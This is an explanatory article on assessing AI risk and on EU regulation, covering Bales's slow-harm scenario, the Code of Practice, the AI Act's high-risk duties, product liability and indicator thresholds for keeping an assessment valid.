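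Bales offers this as a plausible scenario, much as NASA engineers study how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. The scenario also assumes that no single government or company comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions exclude the more familiar story in which one superintelligent system takes over. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and omits benefits such as better cyber defence, so the paper can't be used to estimate how likely the outcome is. If each of the three claims had a 30% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be 2.7%, before accounting for any doubt about the assumptions.

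Some of the evidence has become stronger since Bales finished writing in February 2025. Bales calls language models' hacking abilities rudimentary, which is no longer true. The claim that harms interact is still the hardest to test, because each harm can look manageable until it coincides with another. Teams can look for interactions by taking pairs of harms they have already found and asking whether one would disable the response to the other. Wisakanto and colleagues include a similar, optional step for pairs of aspects.

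### The European Code of Practice

Some companies now have to write scenarios like these. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code, which CSET dates to 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that signs takes these steps before it releases a model:

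1. It lists the systemic risks the model could pose, using incident records, information about similar models and other evidence.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk.
3. It builds on the scenarios to model how the risk could lead to harm.
4. It estimates the probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it is.

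ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society.

The Code sets strict requirements for process but leaves much of the content to the company. The scenarios must be "appropriate" in number and detail, and the company makes the first judgment about what is appropriate. The company's methods must be at least state of the art, but the leading methods in this field are early prototypes. The EU's AI Office receives the full report, while the public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

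Three kinds of harm are easy to miss under the Code. The safety chapter covers models, not the systems that other companies build from them, though a model's provider should consider foreseeable systems. A hospital that buys a chatbot built on the model has no duties under the chapter. The four compulsory risks also don't include unemployment, environmental damage or an arms race between countries. A company could add these to its own list, but it has little reason to look hard for them. Finally, the combined effect of many companies' models is central to Bales's scenario, but the Code doesn't clearly make any of those companies responsible for it.

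For the four compulsory risks, companies must define measurable levels based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. This approach works better for the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon than for slow harms, where the danger may depend on how many people rely on the model rather than on anything new it can do. Companies can use other criteria for risks outside the four.

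The Code also applies to few companies. The experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced ones. Chin thinks developers' work is necessary but not enough, because much of what turns a capability into a catastrophe is outside their control.

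### What experts dispute

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes between problems that lack scientific consensus, problems where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. A new experiment could help with the first kind, but hardly with the last.

Sources disagree about what a risk is. The general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Chin uses the first definition, while Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the second. The choice affects which harms an assessment finds. A barista's broken childcare arrangements harm her, but they hardly affect a coffee chain's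 objectives unless she quits or complains. The safety definition is therefore better for finding harm to outsiders.

Experts also disagree about whether to use numbers. Chin leaves them out, while Wisakanto and colleagues argue that rough probability bands are more useful than calling something "plausible". Using bands does make disagreements visible. For example, if two assessors put the same step at 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, they know where to look for evidence. But the final score can hide the disagreement, so decision-makers should see the range of estimates for each step.

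Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to make a model do something dangerous in testing doesn't prove that it can't. They also criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on narrow scenarios and treating continued development as the default. They would rather cover many risks roughly than examine a few in depth. This makes sense for a first search, but a company deciding whether to release a model that can answer detailed questions about viruses also needs to examine that risk in depth.

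Few people work on these questions. Chin and Wisakanto co-wrote the 2026 paper with 27 others, and Ziosi helped to lead the drafting of the Code, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. The paper also leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable, although these are the main protection against context change.

### Duties for high-risk systems

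The AI Act has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk because of how people use them. The hypothetical ambulance service's software would be high-risk, since the Act's list includes AI that sets priorities for emergency calls. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have applied to the targeting software used in the Minab strike.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the ambulance software, the intended use includes ranking calls during a heatwave, unless the instructions exclude it. Foreseeable misuse could include dispatchers sending crews to the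 top call without reading the rest of the list.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. This limit matters when a system causes harm while working correctly. The provider of an ambulance dispatch system could design it to raise a call's rank the longer the call waits, but couldn't give the city more ambulances.

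Article 72 also requires the provider to run **post-market monitoring**, collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after its release. Under Article 9, the provider must use those data to look for further risks. The organisation using the system must monitor it too. If the organisation has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

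Most of this is not yet in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules days before they were due to start. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the delay and describes two new bans, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

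| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Obligations for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as ranking emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

### Does the law notice when the world changes?

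A high-risk system must pass an assessment before its release and another after a **substantial modification**. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. One objection is that changes in the world outside the system don't trigger a new assessment.

The Act's wording supports the objection. If a disease becomes rarer and most of a diagnostic tool's alarms become false, the tool has not been substantially modified, so it doesn't need a new assessment. The same is true of the ambulance software in its first long heatwave. Yet an unplanned update that makes the software safer could require a new assessment if it affects the system's compliance. Likewise, the Act as adopted in 2024 mostly exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, until their design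 changes significantly.

The objection goes too far as a criticism of the whole Act, though. Post-market monitoring is partly meant to detect such changes, and a provider that finds a new risk must deal with it even if the system has not changed. Article 82 goes further by letting authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which is close to a legal description of correct-operation harm.

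The Act lacks an automatic trigger. A change in the patients is harder to notice than a new version of the software, because someone has to measure it. Monitoring that focuses on the system's performance can also miss harm elsewhere, such as the police delays that ShotSpotter caused in Chicago.

The Code is better on this point. A company that signs it must report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's use changes significantly, or if a similar model has a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update every six months. Providers of high-risk systems could usefully do the same, although the Code doesn't apply to them.

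### What product liability adds

The AI Act sets out what companies must do in advance, while the revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays after a product has hurt someone. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that EU countries had to adopt by that date. Software, including AI, now clearly counts as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

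A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Software can therefore be defective even if it does exactly what its designers wanted.

The directive also partly covers changes in the world. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from the lack of an update that was within their control and necessary to keep the product safe. If the maker of the ambulance software knew the software misjudged heatstroke and could have sent out a corrected version, a patient's family would have a much stronger claim. A court would still have to decide whether that update was necessary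 for safety.

People harmed by software often can't show what went wrong, as happened in Arkansas. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. This could make companies reluctant to write down frightening scenarios that a claimant might later use in court. But a company that writes nothing down may breach its duties under the AI Act, and breaching safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered also creates a presumption of defect. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but this includes knowledge the company itself didn't have.

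The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. It wouldn't compensate a worker for unstable hours, or a society for the slow loss of its influence. It is also of little use against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Keeping an assessment valid

An assessment made before release is true only for the conditions it assumed. To know when it has expired, an organisation can write down its deployment assumptions, choose an indicator for each, and set a threshold that triggers a review. The ambulance service's list might start like this, with invented thresholds:

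| Assumption | Indicator | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| Calls resemble those in the training data | Share of callers with symptoms of heatstroke | It doubles within a week |
| Dispatchers have time to check the ranking | Calls per dispatcher per hour | It exceeds the highest rate tested in drills |
| Callers describe their symptoms honestly | Share of top-ranked calls that crews find are not urgent | It exceeds 26% in a weekly sample |
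| Staff can manage without the software | Time since the last drill without it | It exceeds six months |
| The software is the version the service tested | Version number | It changes |

Four of the five assumptions are about the surroundings, and checks on the software alone would miss them.

A lower threshold misses fewer changes but raises more false alarms. Suppose crews normally find that 20% of top-ranked calls are not urgent, and the service checks a random 200 of these calls each week. Chance alone will push the non-urgent share of the sample above 26% about once a year. If callers start to exaggerate and the true share rises to 30%, the sample will exceed 26% in nearly nine weeks out of ten, so the service will probably notice within a week or two. A threshold of 30% would almost never give a false alarm, but it would miss the same change in about half of weeks. A service with many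 indicators needs stricter thresholds or more staff, because each indicator adds false alarms.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for starting the next assessment. They also distinguish indicators of rising risk from indicators of whether a safeguard still works. The ambulance service could watch for rising risk by tracking heat warnings, and check its safeguard by counting how many waiting patients the nurse phones back.

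The indicators for a catastrophe have to come from the early steps of the scenario, because a company can't wait for deaths before it acts. With an engineered virus, for example, it can measure how much help its model gives at each stage of making one, and set a level at which it stops the release. The level has to be low enough to leave time for a response. If a model's score rises by 10 points between versions and the danger starts at 80, a threshold of 75 could be useless, because the next version might go straight from 74 to 84.

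The organisation should add to the list whenever a complaint, near miss or surprising use reveals a missing assumption. Repeating the whole assessment on a fixed date also makes sense, even if no indicator has changed.
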